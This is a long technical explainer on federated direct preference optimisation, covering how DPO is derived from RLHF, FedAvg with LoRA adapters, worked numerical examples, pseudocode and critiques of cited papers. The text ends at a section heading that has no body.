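# Federated direct preference optimisation: aligning a language model with clients' preferences without a reward model

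## What is value alignment from preference data, and why do it across clients?

Federated direct preference optimisation (federated DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses without collecting those choices in one place. Each person or organisation that holds such data trains a copy of the model on it locally, and a central server averages the resulting changes into a single shared model. The method combines value alignment from preference data, the stage of training in which a developer adjusts a model towards the responses that people favour, with federated learning, in which many parties train one model without sharing their data.

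### How a chat model learns preferences

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, the paper that proposed federated DPO, divide the making of a chat model into three stages.

The first stage is pre-training. A developer runs a neural network over a very large body of text and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well. The resulting base model has a great deal of general knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Italy?" A base model may continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in a row in its training text.

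Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. One example in *OpenFedLLM* pairs a question about the full name of the AI conference ICML with the response "International Conference on Machine Learning." After training on enough of these pairs, the model learns to respond to a question with an answer.

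The third stage, preference training, uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked by an annotator as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Suppose a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt. Both responses contain the same correct advice, but one sets it out in four short steps and the other buries it in a long paragraph about the chemistry of wine. The annotator prefers the first. This pair is about helpfulness, and it captures information that instruction tuning tends to miss, since the same answer can be written in many forms and people like some better than others. Other pairs are about harmlessness. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the prompt asks how to make a bomb, the preferred response declines, and the dispreferred response begins to list the steps.

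The established way to learn from such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses as the annotators would, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made the approach prominent. Its labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human data to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later, simpler method that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

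Developers now often add a fourth stage. The training recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) consists of instruction tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. DPO is a common choice for the preference stage, but *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against a ready-made reward model, so that the model would learn from its own fresh outputs rather than from a fixed set of pairs.

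A preference pair records one choice between two texts, and "value" in this literature means whatever such choices express, rather than a list of principles given to the model. The bomb pair expresses what most people would call a moral judgement and the stain pair expresses a taste in layout, but DPO treats them in the same way. The chooser doesn't have to be a person. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt comes with four responses from different language models, each scored by an AI system. They took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and picked the dispreferred one at random from the other three. A model trained on those pairs aligns with the scoring system's judgements, and with human values only so far as those judgements match them.

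### Federated learning

Developers ordinarily gather all their preference pairs on their own machines, but federated learning removes the need for this. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from the photos people take and the words they type on their mobile phones without uploading either.

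In federated learning, the parties that hold the data are called clients and the coordinator is called the server. In each communication round, the server sends the current shared model to a selection of clients. Each client takes several local steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters computed from a batch of its own data, and sends the changed model back. The server averages the models it receives to produce the shared model for the next round. A client with 900 examples counts nine times as much as a client with 100. This procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. Clients take several local steps between uploads because sending a model over a network takes more time and resources than computing on a device. McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

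McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks produces a useful model. They used pairs of small networks for recognising handwritten digits, and trained the two networks in each pair on separate sets of 600 images. The average fitted the full training set clearly better than either network alone when the two had started from the same parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different random ones. FedAvg relies on a shared starting point, since every client begins each round from the same model.

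In that check, however, both networks trained on images drawn at random from a single collection. Real clients' data rarely resembles a random sample of one population. A person's messages reflect that person's habits, and a hospital's prompts differ from a law firm's. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) distinguishes this ordinary heterogeneity from conflicting preferences. Clients with different prompts may still agree on which response to any given prompt is better, but clients may also give opposite labels to the same pair of responses, and more data does not remove that conflict.

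*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) compares two settings for federated learning. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always available and able to take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion of them. A given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and 5% or more of the phones in a round can be expected to drop out. The best-known working systems, such as Google's Gboard keyboard, are cross-device, but they train models far smaller than a chat model.

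With its present computing demands, federated DPO suits institutions much better than phones. Ye and colleagues ran their preference training, with a model of about 7 billion parameters, on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor that an organisation with its own servers can provide. They consider training on phones harder because of limited memory, intermittent connections and the volume of communication, though they expect smaller models to make it feasible.

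Exchanging billions of parameters every round would be a heavy burden even for institutions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised in *LoRA* to make fine-tuning in general more efficient, removes most of that burden. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains two small matrices, together called an adapter, whose product is added to the frozen one. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, clients trained and sent about 4.2 million parameters out of 6.7 billion, or 0.06%.

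### The origin of federated value alignment

Ye and colleagues combined these parts in February 2024 in OpenFedLLM, a software framework for instruction tuning and preference training across clients. Of the three earlier federated frameworks they compared it with, two offered instruction tuning and none offered preference training. They called preference training across clients "federated value alignment" and described its aim as a model that adheres to the clients' ethical guidelines and societal values. Their proposed method, FedDPO, is FedAvg with DPO as the loss that each client minimises on its own preference pairs.

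*OpenFedLLM* was motivated mostly by a shortage of data. It cited an estimate that high-quality public data would run out before 2026, and noted that a great deal of good data sits unused in organisations that cannot publish it, few of which have enough to train a strong model alone. That date has come, and the shortage does not look acute, at least for preference data. The *Rufus-Air* recipe, for example, needed no new human annotation. The *OpenFedLLM* experiments used public datasets divided among five simulated clients, not private preferences. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it leaves open whether real organisations have preference pairs that they would train on and would not share.

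### The case for keeping preference data local

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) make a more ambitious case in their November position paper, *Vision Paper*. They dispute what they call the centralization assumption, the belief that a developer must gather, store and process people's judgements about model outputs in one place. They argue that distributed training is "necessary (not merely useful)" on three grounds: privacy and data sovereignty, representation, and scale.

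The privacy argument for keeping preference data on the client is that preference pairs can reveal sensitive information. A clinician who rates a model's reply to a diagnostic query may be handling a patient's health information. A lawyer's rating of a statutory interpretation may reflect privileged deliberation, and a citizen's rating of political commentary reveals something about their politics. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits organisations to the data they need for a stated purpose and restricts the reuse of those data for another purpose. A hospital that collected ratings to improve one tool could not assume that it may pass them on to train a general model. HIPAA, the American law on health information, governs preference data from health care. Jiang and colleagues reason that if the pairs never leave the client, the problematic transfer never happens,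 and they describe this arrangement as "architecturally compliant".

This claim is too strong, partly by their own account. In the same passage they concede that the legality of central collection depends on consent, de-identification, data processing agreements and how each jurisdiction interprets its rules. Central collection must therefore be lawful in some cases, and federated training can be legally necessary only in the others. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* says more defensibly that preference data "often cannot be centralized".

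Storing data locally does not settle whether a federated project is legal. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated projects between organisations in health care, finance and research. Such projects still have to satisfy GDPR and similar rules, and several sets of rules at once when the clients are in different countries. Every organisation's legal team has to approve the project. All the interviewees described projects that ran under legal contracts, and in every deployment the clients trusted a single party to coordinate the training. Kuo and colleagues conclude that adoption between organisations remains limited, and the obstacles their interviewees stressed were more often organisational than technical. Model updates can also disclose something about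 the data behind them, so privacy requires protection beyond FedAvg. Federated training is still useful because an organisation that may not or will not hand over its preference pairs can contribute to a shared model, provided that its lawyers accept the sharing of updates.

The complaint about representation is well founded. Jiang and colleagues cite analyses which found that English-language, Western and high-income perspectives dominate preference datasets, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also lists a narrow population of labellers among the limits of RLHF. Jiang and colleagues trace the bias to how developers recruit annotators, since a pool that one company can hire, check and pay tends to be concentrated in a few places. They propose letting institutions everywhere train on their own judgements, and imagine a rural hospital in Kenya, a legal clinic in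 Bangladesh and a community media organisation in Bolivia taking part.

Whether federated training would bring those participants in is much less certain. A client needs suitable hardware, staff who can run the training and a stock of labelled pairs. Kuo and colleagues heard that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets, and that the engineering costs of a federated system are high even for organisations that want one. The hospital in Kenya would probably find it easier to send annotations to a developer than to maintain a training server. Clients that do take part may still have little influence, because FedAvg weights them by the size of their datasets. A clinic with 500 of a federation's 50,000 pairs gets 1% of the weight, about what it would have had if a developer had pooled the data. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar,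 2026), by two of FedDPO's three authors, describes a single shared policy as "fundamentally at odds" with the differing preferences found in practice. The representation argument therefore supports combining wider participation with some form of personalisation, and plain FedDPO provides at most the wider participation.

The argument from scale has the least evidence. Jiang and colleagues claim that the annotation effort of central pipelines grows faster than linearly as developers add models, domains and languages, and that aligning one frontier model already involves thousands of contractors. They cite no source for either claim. Adding clients adds computing power, and it may add preference pairs that already exist as a by-product of ordinary work. But if a federation needs new judgements, its clients have to do the annotation. Central developers have meanwhile found a cheaper source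 of preference data in AI feedback, such as UltraFeedback. AI feedback has obvious drawbacks as a record of what people value, but it weakens the claim that central collection is close to its limit.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that distributing training across clients makes it more robust, because an attacker who corrupts a central dataset can damage every model trained on it, while a malicious client controls only its own contribution. This holds only if the server can limit the harm from a bad update, and they admit that no existing method reliably distinguishes an attacker from an honest client with unusual preferences.

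They anticipate the objection that central alignment already works. They answer that privacy enforcement, deployment in regulated sectors and demand for annotation are all increasing, and that research infrastructure takes years to build, so the work should start before central methods fail. This may well justify funding research, but it is a forecast without figures, which is weak support for the word "necessary".

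## How does DPO learn from preferred and dispreferred responses without a reward model?

A client in FedDPO minimises the same loss as a developer who holds every preference pair in one place, so a single dataset is enough to explain how DPO works. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They derived it from RLHF, which first fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. They showed that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, a simple loss on the pairs has the same optimum as these two stages.

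Let x be a prompt and y a response. In a preference pair, y_w is the preferred ("winning") response and y_l is the dispreferred ("losing") one. The policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces response y given prompt x. A language model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A developer can compute it for any existing response with one pass through the model, without generating text. All logarithms are natural.

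### A model of choice

RLHF and DPO both need a rule that connects people's choices to some underlying quality of the responses. They usually take it from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

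Here y₁ ≻ y₂ means that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. If the four short steps for removing a wine stain have a reward 1 higher than the long paragraph about chemistry, about 73 annotators in 100 should pick the steps. If the difference is 3, about 95 should. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

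In the first stage of RLHF, the developer trains a reward model to estimate r. The loss on one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the rewards under which the annotators' choices were most probable.

### From the reward to the best policy

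The second stage of RLHF trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over prompts in the dataset and responses that the policy itself generates. π_ref is the reference policy, usually the instruction-tuned model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy, which limits how far the model changes to increase reward. Generated text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate this objective through the sampled responses. RLHF therefore normally uses a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

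For any reward function, however, the policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products, π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

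The proof starts by combining both parts of the objective, which are averages over the policy's responses, into the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so it is enough to minimise the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r.

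In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy produces A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. A has a reward of 0.1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for A is therefore e, about 2.72, and the factor for B is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.680 for A and 0.75 for B. Their sum, Z, is 1.430, so the best policy produces A 47.5% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy and raises the share of A to 71%.

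Earlier papers had used this formula, but Z(x) makes it hard to apply to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of these and the responses of every other length. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues instead used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

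r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

This still contains Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is therefore the same for both, and subtraction removes it:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

The two-response example confirms this. The best policy raised A from 25% to 47.5%, and 0.1 × log(0.475/0.25) is 0.064. It lowered B from 75% to 52.5%, and 0.1 × log(0.525/0.75) is −0.036. The difference between these two values is 0.1, the same as the difference between the original rewards, and we did not need Z to calculate it.

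The probability of a person's choice now depends on two policies and on no reward function. The optimal policy π_r is still unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place and adjusts its parameters θ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For one pair, the margin is

h = β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)),

and the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(h) over all the pairs in the dataset.

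This is the reward model's loss with h in place of the difference between two scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* as ordinary binary classification. The input is a prompt with two responses, the label records which one the annotator chose, and σ(h) is the predicted probability of that choice. Computing the loss for each pair requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy. In FedDPO, Ye and colleagues used the same instruction-tuned model as the reference policy for every client.

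### What an update does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, written ∇, which is the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The derivative of −log σ(h) with respect to h is −σ(−h). The reference policy does not change during training, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of h. The gradient of the loss is therefore

−β × the average of σ(−h) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)).

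A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor σ(−h) weights each pair. It equals 1 − σ(h), the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite of the annotator's choice. The weight is near 1 for pairs that the model gets badly wrong and near 0 for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

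The weight should be σ(−h), but the sign is easy to get wrong. Jiang and colleagues, in their position paper, print it as σ(h), yet they describe it as large while the policy does not yet distinguish the two responses and as falling to zero once it separates them, which is true only of σ(−h). With σ(h), training would give the most weight to the pairs the policy had already learned. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar mistake in an appendix, although the gradient in their main text is right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also print the correct form. The two forms agree at the start of training, when h is 0 and both equal 0.5.

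An example with one pair shows how the loss changes during training. It uses β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The log-ratio of a response is log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin h is then 0, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. If the log-ratio after some training is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the dispreferred one, the preferred response is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the dispreferred one is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is now 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, the loss is 0.474, and the weight is 0.378. The table adds two other states of the same pair.

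| State of the policy | Log-ratio of y_w | Log-ratio of y_l | h | Loss | Weight σ(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Preferred up, dispreferred down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Both down, dispreferred further | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Preferred down, dispreferred up | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

When β is small, large changes in probability change the loss only modestly. In the second row, the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 148, yet the pair keeps three quarters of its initial weight. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios would give h = 2.5 and a weight of 0.076, so the pair would barely influence the model. A larger β therefore leads to smaller departures from the reference policy, as it does in RLHF.

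The second and third rows have the same loss, although the preferred response in the third has become less likely than it was before training. The gradient for a single pair pushes the preferred response's probability up, but the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, and updates for other pairs change the same parameters. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses may lose probability while their ratio moves in the desired direction. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not directly control which ones.

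A positive margin means only that the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one are higher than they were under the reference policy. The preferred response can still be the less likely of the two. Suppose the reference policy makes the dispreferred response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the preferred one. After the change in the second row, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, but the dispreferred response is still about 148 times as likely.

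Yang and colleagues argue from cases like this that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. The derivation does not need that condition, because the formula for the optimal policy holds for any reward function. The two-response example breaks the condition, since the optimal policy produces A only 47.5% of the time, but the log-ratios still recover the difference in reward exactly. RLHF can therefore also leave the dispreferred response more likely, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They are right to warn, however, that a falling DPO loss does not show that the model has become more likely to produce the preferred response than the dispreferred one.

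### The implicit reward

With DPO, the developer does not train or store a separate network for scoring responses. In RLHF, that network is often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so it can be as large as the policy. DPO still uses a second language model, the reference policy, but does not update it.

The policy still defines an implicit reward for each response, β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and h is the difference between two of these rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses the term "induced reward" for the reward under which a policy is optimal. In these terms, reward modelling finds the reward that best explains people's choices, while DPO finds the policy whose induced reward best explains them. A developer can use the implicit reward to score responses the model has never seen, although Yang and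 colleagues cite evidence that it generalises worse than an explicit reward model when the data change.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that this shortcut does not, in principle, restrict the rewards that DPO can learn. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent functions predict the same choices, since the added amount cancels within each pair of responses, and they have the same optimal policy. If the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero, each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). DPO therefore discards only the overall level of reward on each prompt, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal. For the same reason, comparing the implicit reward of a stain-removal answer with that of a poem has no clear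 meaning.

The proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution, but a real network is less flexible, and a client that trains only a LoRA adapter has even less flexibility. Jiang and colleagues raise the possibility that a very small adapter cannot increase one log-probability and decrease another at the same time, but leave this as an open problem.

Sharing an optimum with RLHF also does not guarantee that training will reach it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large, a small model even then, to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. They knew the true reward because it came from an existing sentiment classifier. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they measured each policy's reward and its divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, and it beat PPO even when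 PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Since the two methods share an objective, the difference came from how well each optimised it. The test is a convincing check on the algebra, but a classifier's sentiment score is a much simpler target than human preferences.

### Assumptions behind the derivation

DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each response has a single score and that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds of choosing one response over the other (the logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of its opposite). Suppose 73% of people choose response A over B and 73% choose B over C. The log-odds are about 1 in each case, so the log-odds of A over C must be their sum, about 2, which means that 88% choose A. If only 75% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the ranking of A above B above C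 is consistent. Circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, violate the condition more severely. Wills and colleagues measure the size of such violations and prove, under some technical conditions, that these violations set a lower bound on the loss that DPO can achieve. A larger network cannot get below this bound, because it still gives each response a single score.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also determines where training should stop. Wills and colleagues show that the ideal margin for a pair equals the log-odds of people's choices. If 73% of annotators favour one response, the ideal margin is about 1, where the majority's and minority's labels push equally hard in opposite directions. But preference datasets often contain only one label per pair. When every recorded choice between two responses goes the same way, the ideal margin is infinite, and the model can always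 reduce the loss on that pair by separating the responses further. The shrinking weight slows this but doesn't stop it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues designed to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption, replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so training reduces any margin that exceeds the target. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed in a synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit where IPO does not.

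DPO also assumes that one reward function underlies all the data. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the standard method treats annotators' preferences as uniform and so tends to favour the majority. This is a particular concern for a federation whose clients disagree.

Standard DPO uses pairs of responses collected before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, asking people to choose between them and then training on the stored choices. Reusing an existing dataset takes less work, but a different model may have written its responses. If that model is not available as a reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference policy, so that its responses more closely resemble those in the dataset.

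Jiang (2026) observes in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* that the gradient for a stored pair depends on how the current policy evaluates the two responses, not on which model wrote them. A client can therefore train on choices its staff made months ago between another model's answers. However, the pairs do not change as the policy does. In RLHF, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, including responses to prompts that no annotator has labelled. If a model begins to make a new kind of mistake during DPO training, the loss penalises that mistake only to the extent that the stored pairs cover it.

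## What happens in one round of federated DPO?

In FedDPO, every client holds the same frozen instruction-tuned model and a small trainable LoRA adapter. Each communication round follows FedAvg with DPO as the local loss, and the server and clients exchange only the adapter. Ye and colleagues use the same procedure for federated instruction tuning, with a different local loss. Using other federated algorithms also requires only small changes. For example, FedProx adds a penalty to the local loss based on the distance between the client's adapter and the shared one.

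### The objective and the algorithm

Let client k hold n_k preference pairs, and let L_k(θ) be the average DPO loss on those pairs when the adapter has parameters θ. With n pairs in the whole federation, the aim is to minimise

L(θ) = Σ_k (n_k / n) × L_k(θ).

L_k is a sum over the client's pairs divided by n_k, so multiplying it by n_k / n gives the same sum divided by n. L(θ) is therefore the average loss over all n pairs, with each pair counted equally. A developer who collected every pair in one place would have the same objective, provided that every client uses the same reference policy, since the loss depends on it.

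In pseudocode, with T rounds and τ local steps per round, the algorithm is:

```
server: set the shared adapter θ to its starting values
for each round t = 1, ..., T:
    server: choose a set S of clients and send them θ
    each client k in S:
        θ_k ← θ
        repeat τ times:
            draw a batch of the client's own preference pairs
            for each pair, compute log π(y_w | x) and log π(y_l | x)
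                under the policy (base model + adapter θ_k)
                and under the reference policy
            h ← β × [(policy's log π(y_w | x) − reference's log π(y_w | x))
                   − (policy's log π(y_l | x) − reference's log π(y_l | x))]
            loss ← average of −log σ(h) over the batch
            θ_k ← θ_k after one optimiser step on the loss
        send θ_k to the server
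    server: θ ← Σ p_k × θ_k over the clients in S,
            where p_k = n_k / (total number of pairs held by S)
```

Jiang gives similar pseudocode but multiplies only the policy's term by β. His main equation correctly multiplies both terms. Anyone who copied the pseudocode would get a nonzero margin before any training.

In the original experiments on preference data, Ye and colleagues ran 100 rounds with five clients and chose two at random for each round. Each chosen client took 10 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on batches of 32 pairs. Each step therefore required computing the log-probabilities of 64 responses under two policies. Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.00001 over the rounds and limited each text to 512 tokens. In UltraFeedback, one of their two preference datasets, a prompt has 223 tokens on average and a preferred response 326. The combined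 average of 549 tokens exceeds the limit, so the clients must have shortened or dropped some texts.

The prompts, responses and labels all stay with the client. The server receives the adapter's weights. To compute the average, it also needs the number of pairs each client holds.

### How the server averages

Suppose two clients take part in a round, one with 3,000 preference pairs and the other with 1,000. One adapter weight starts at 0.10. Local training raises it to 0.14 at the larger client and lowers it to 0.06 at the smaller one. The server computes 0.75 × 0.14 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.12 and does the same for every other weight in the adapter. The weight rises overall because the two changes are the same size, but the larger client's counts three times as much. Jiang and colleagues have clients upload the change in each weight instead of its new value. This gives the same result, because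 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04 is also 0.12.

The weights p_k depend on which clients take part. If the server chooses clients at random, small clients can have more influence than their share of the data. Suppose three clients hold 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 pairs, and the server picks two of them each round with equal chances. The largest client has a weight of 0.75 in the two-thirds of rounds it joins and no weight in the others, so its average weight is 0.5, although it holds 60% of the pairs. Each small client averages 0.25 with 20% of the pairs. To count every pair equally, the server should either include all clients in every round or correct the weights for the sampling.

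### When averaging matches training on pooled data

A round of FedDPO is equivalent to one gradient step on the pooled loss L if all clients take part and each takes a single plain gradient step, with the same learning rate η, on its full dataset. Client k's new adapter is then θ − η∇L_k(θ), and the weighted average of these adapters is θ − η Σ (n_k / n)∇L_k(θ), which equals θ − η∇L(θ). If clients use random batches instead of their full datasets, the two updates are equal on average.

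The match no longer holds when clients take several local steps. After the first step, each client computes its gradient at its own updated adapter instead of a shared one. The DPO gradient also gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, and each client's model learns that client's pairs first. Averaging the clients' results after ten local steps therefore generally gives a different model from taking ten steps on the pooled data. The local models may also move apart when clients' preferences differ, which is called client drift.

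With AdamW, federated training doesn't match pooled training even when each client takes only one local step, because AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On its first step, it moves a parameter by about the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. Suppose the gradient for one weight is −1 at the client with 3,000 pairs and +9 at the client with 1,000. The pooled gradient is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 9 = 1.5, so training on pooled data would lower the weight. But with AdamW, the larger client raises the weight by η and the smaller one lowers it by η, so their weighted average raises it by 0.5η. This example is extreme, but it shows that federated and pooled DPO can update the model differently even though they share an objective.

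### Communication and memory

In the original experiments, clients trained and sent 4.194 million parameters, out of 6,738 million. These correspond to rank-8 adapters on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices, and the rank is their shorter dimension. Each large matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while its adapter has 65,536.

If each number takes 16 bits, an adapter is about 8.4 MB and the whole model is about 13.5 GB. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, uploading the adapter takes under a second, while uploading the model would take about 18 minutes. A client that joins two of every five rounds uploads about 336 MB over the 100 rounds and downloads the same amount. If it sent the full model instead, it would upload about 540 GB.

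Jiang and colleagues give a much higher figure, which is probably a mistake. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model of 7 billion parameters has about 168 million parameters, or 670 MB at 32 bits per number. Doubling the rank in the original set-up would give only 8.4 million, and even adapters on all the large matrices in each layer would need about 40 million. They also claim that such an adapter reduces communication about 2,000-fold, which implies about 3.5 million parameters. Their conclusion that organisations can manage the traffic holds whether or not the estimate is right.

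LoRA also saves memory on the client's machine. AdamW stores two running averages for every parameter it trains. At 32 bits each, these take about 34 MB for the adapter but would take about 54 GB for the whole model. Ye and colleagues also stored the frozen base model with 8 bits per parameter, reducing it to about 6.7 GB. LoRA saves much less of the memory needed for the intermediate results of each step.

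### Using the base model as the reference policy

The reference policy would normally require a second copy of the model in memory, but LoRA makes this unnecessary. The policy is the frozen instruction-tuned model plus the adapter, so switching off the adapter gives exactly the reference policy. A client can get all four log-probabilities by running each pair through the model once with the adapter and once without it. With the 8-bit base model, avoiding the second copy saves another 6.7 GB. One of the adapter's two matrices usually starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect and the policy equals the reference policy when training begins.

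TRL, a Hugging Face library with a widely used implementation of DPO, supports this arrangement. According to *peft integration*, a guide to using TRL with adapters, the trainer automatically uses the frozen base model as the reference. This is correct only if the base model already includes the instruction tuning. If a developer did the instruction tuning with a LoRA adapter too, switching off every adapter would give the model from before instruction tuning. For this case, the first option listed in an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* is to load two instances of the model. A federation can avoid the second instance by merging the instruction-tuning adapter into the base weights before the first round.

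Over repeated rounds, the reference policy can also change unintentionally. According to Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* documentation, if the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the policy as it was before DPO training started. A client that builds a new trainer each round and loads the latest shared adapter into it could therefore get the latest shared model as its reference every time. Clients can check for this by looking at the loss at the start of each round. It should be 0.693 in the first round, when the policy equals the reference policy. If it is exactly 0.693 again at the start of the second, after the shared adapter has changed, the reference has probably changed too.

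Clients can also compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them. The training code of Ai2, a non-profit research institute, does this for ordinary DPO and then removes the reference model from memory. In FedDPO, a client with 3,000 pairs would store 6,000 numbers before its first round and would not need to run the reference policy again unless that policy or the client's pairs changed.

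### The error from averaging LoRA adapters

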